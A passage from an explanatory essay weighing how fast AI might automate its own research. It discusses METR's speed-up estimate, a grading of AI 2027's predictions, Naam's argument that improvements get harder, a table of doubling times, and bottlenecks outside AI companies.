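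The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because several start from METR's estimate or from the staff polls that METR considered weak. If AI's contribution turned out to be much smaller than 1.7, most of the dates would be later.

The group has made errors in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. Yet the speed-up that METR's figures imply is five months ahead of the same scenario. The group's model was too optimistic about benchmarks and too cautious about acceleration, so it is probably missing something, but Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what.

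### Whether each improvement gets harder

AI could automate its own development without causing progress to keep accelerating. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

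The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in 2014, arguing that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. If so, the problems facing a self-improving AI would get harder about as fast as its abilities improved, or faster. He pointed out that Intel already had thousands of clever engineers and huge amounts of computing power, and used its existing chips to design better ones. Its chips improved for decades without a sudden leap.

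Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research *e* times as productive, but that the next doubling takes *d* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *d*/*e* times as long as the one before, so the argument depends on this ratio. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Gain in productivity (*e*) | Growth in difficulty (*d*) | Time for the first four doublings, in months |
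|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

If productivity keeps growing faster than difficulty, as in the first row, infinitely many doublings would occur before the end of the second year, though in reality some physical limit would stop them. Naam expects difficulty to grow faster. His argument applies to fast minds as well as clever ones. If the next improvement takes 100 times as much research as the last, a mind that thinks ten times faster will still need ten times as long to find it.

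Intel is an imperfect comparison. Better chips sped up its engineers' calculations, but the engineers still thought at the same speed, and a new chip factory takes years to build. An AI company can hand over more of its researchers' own work to each new model. METR's findings suggest that the recent gain in productivity has been large. But one acceleration can't show whether research will get harder fast enough to cancel out such gains, and Davidson thinks it "could go either way".

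### Bottlenecks outside the AI companies

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's estimate and still expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. They argued in their guide that the important bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the AI system, and faster research doesn't remove them. A hospital that buys a better model for reading scans has to test it on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If new models arrive every six months instead of every twelve, the hospital may skip more of them.

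Some outside bottlenecks also slow the development of the models themselves. Chips come from factories that take years to build. A company that wants its model to become a better teacher has to check whether pupils still remember a lesson months later, and an agent can't shorten that wait. Progress on well-specified tasks could therefore be much faster than progress on tasks like teaching.

The reply is less convincing for what happens inside AI companies. They can use their models for research without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt them, and Anthropic's employees work with new models before the public can. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly about what a company might build this way, which slow adoption by hospitals would not delay.
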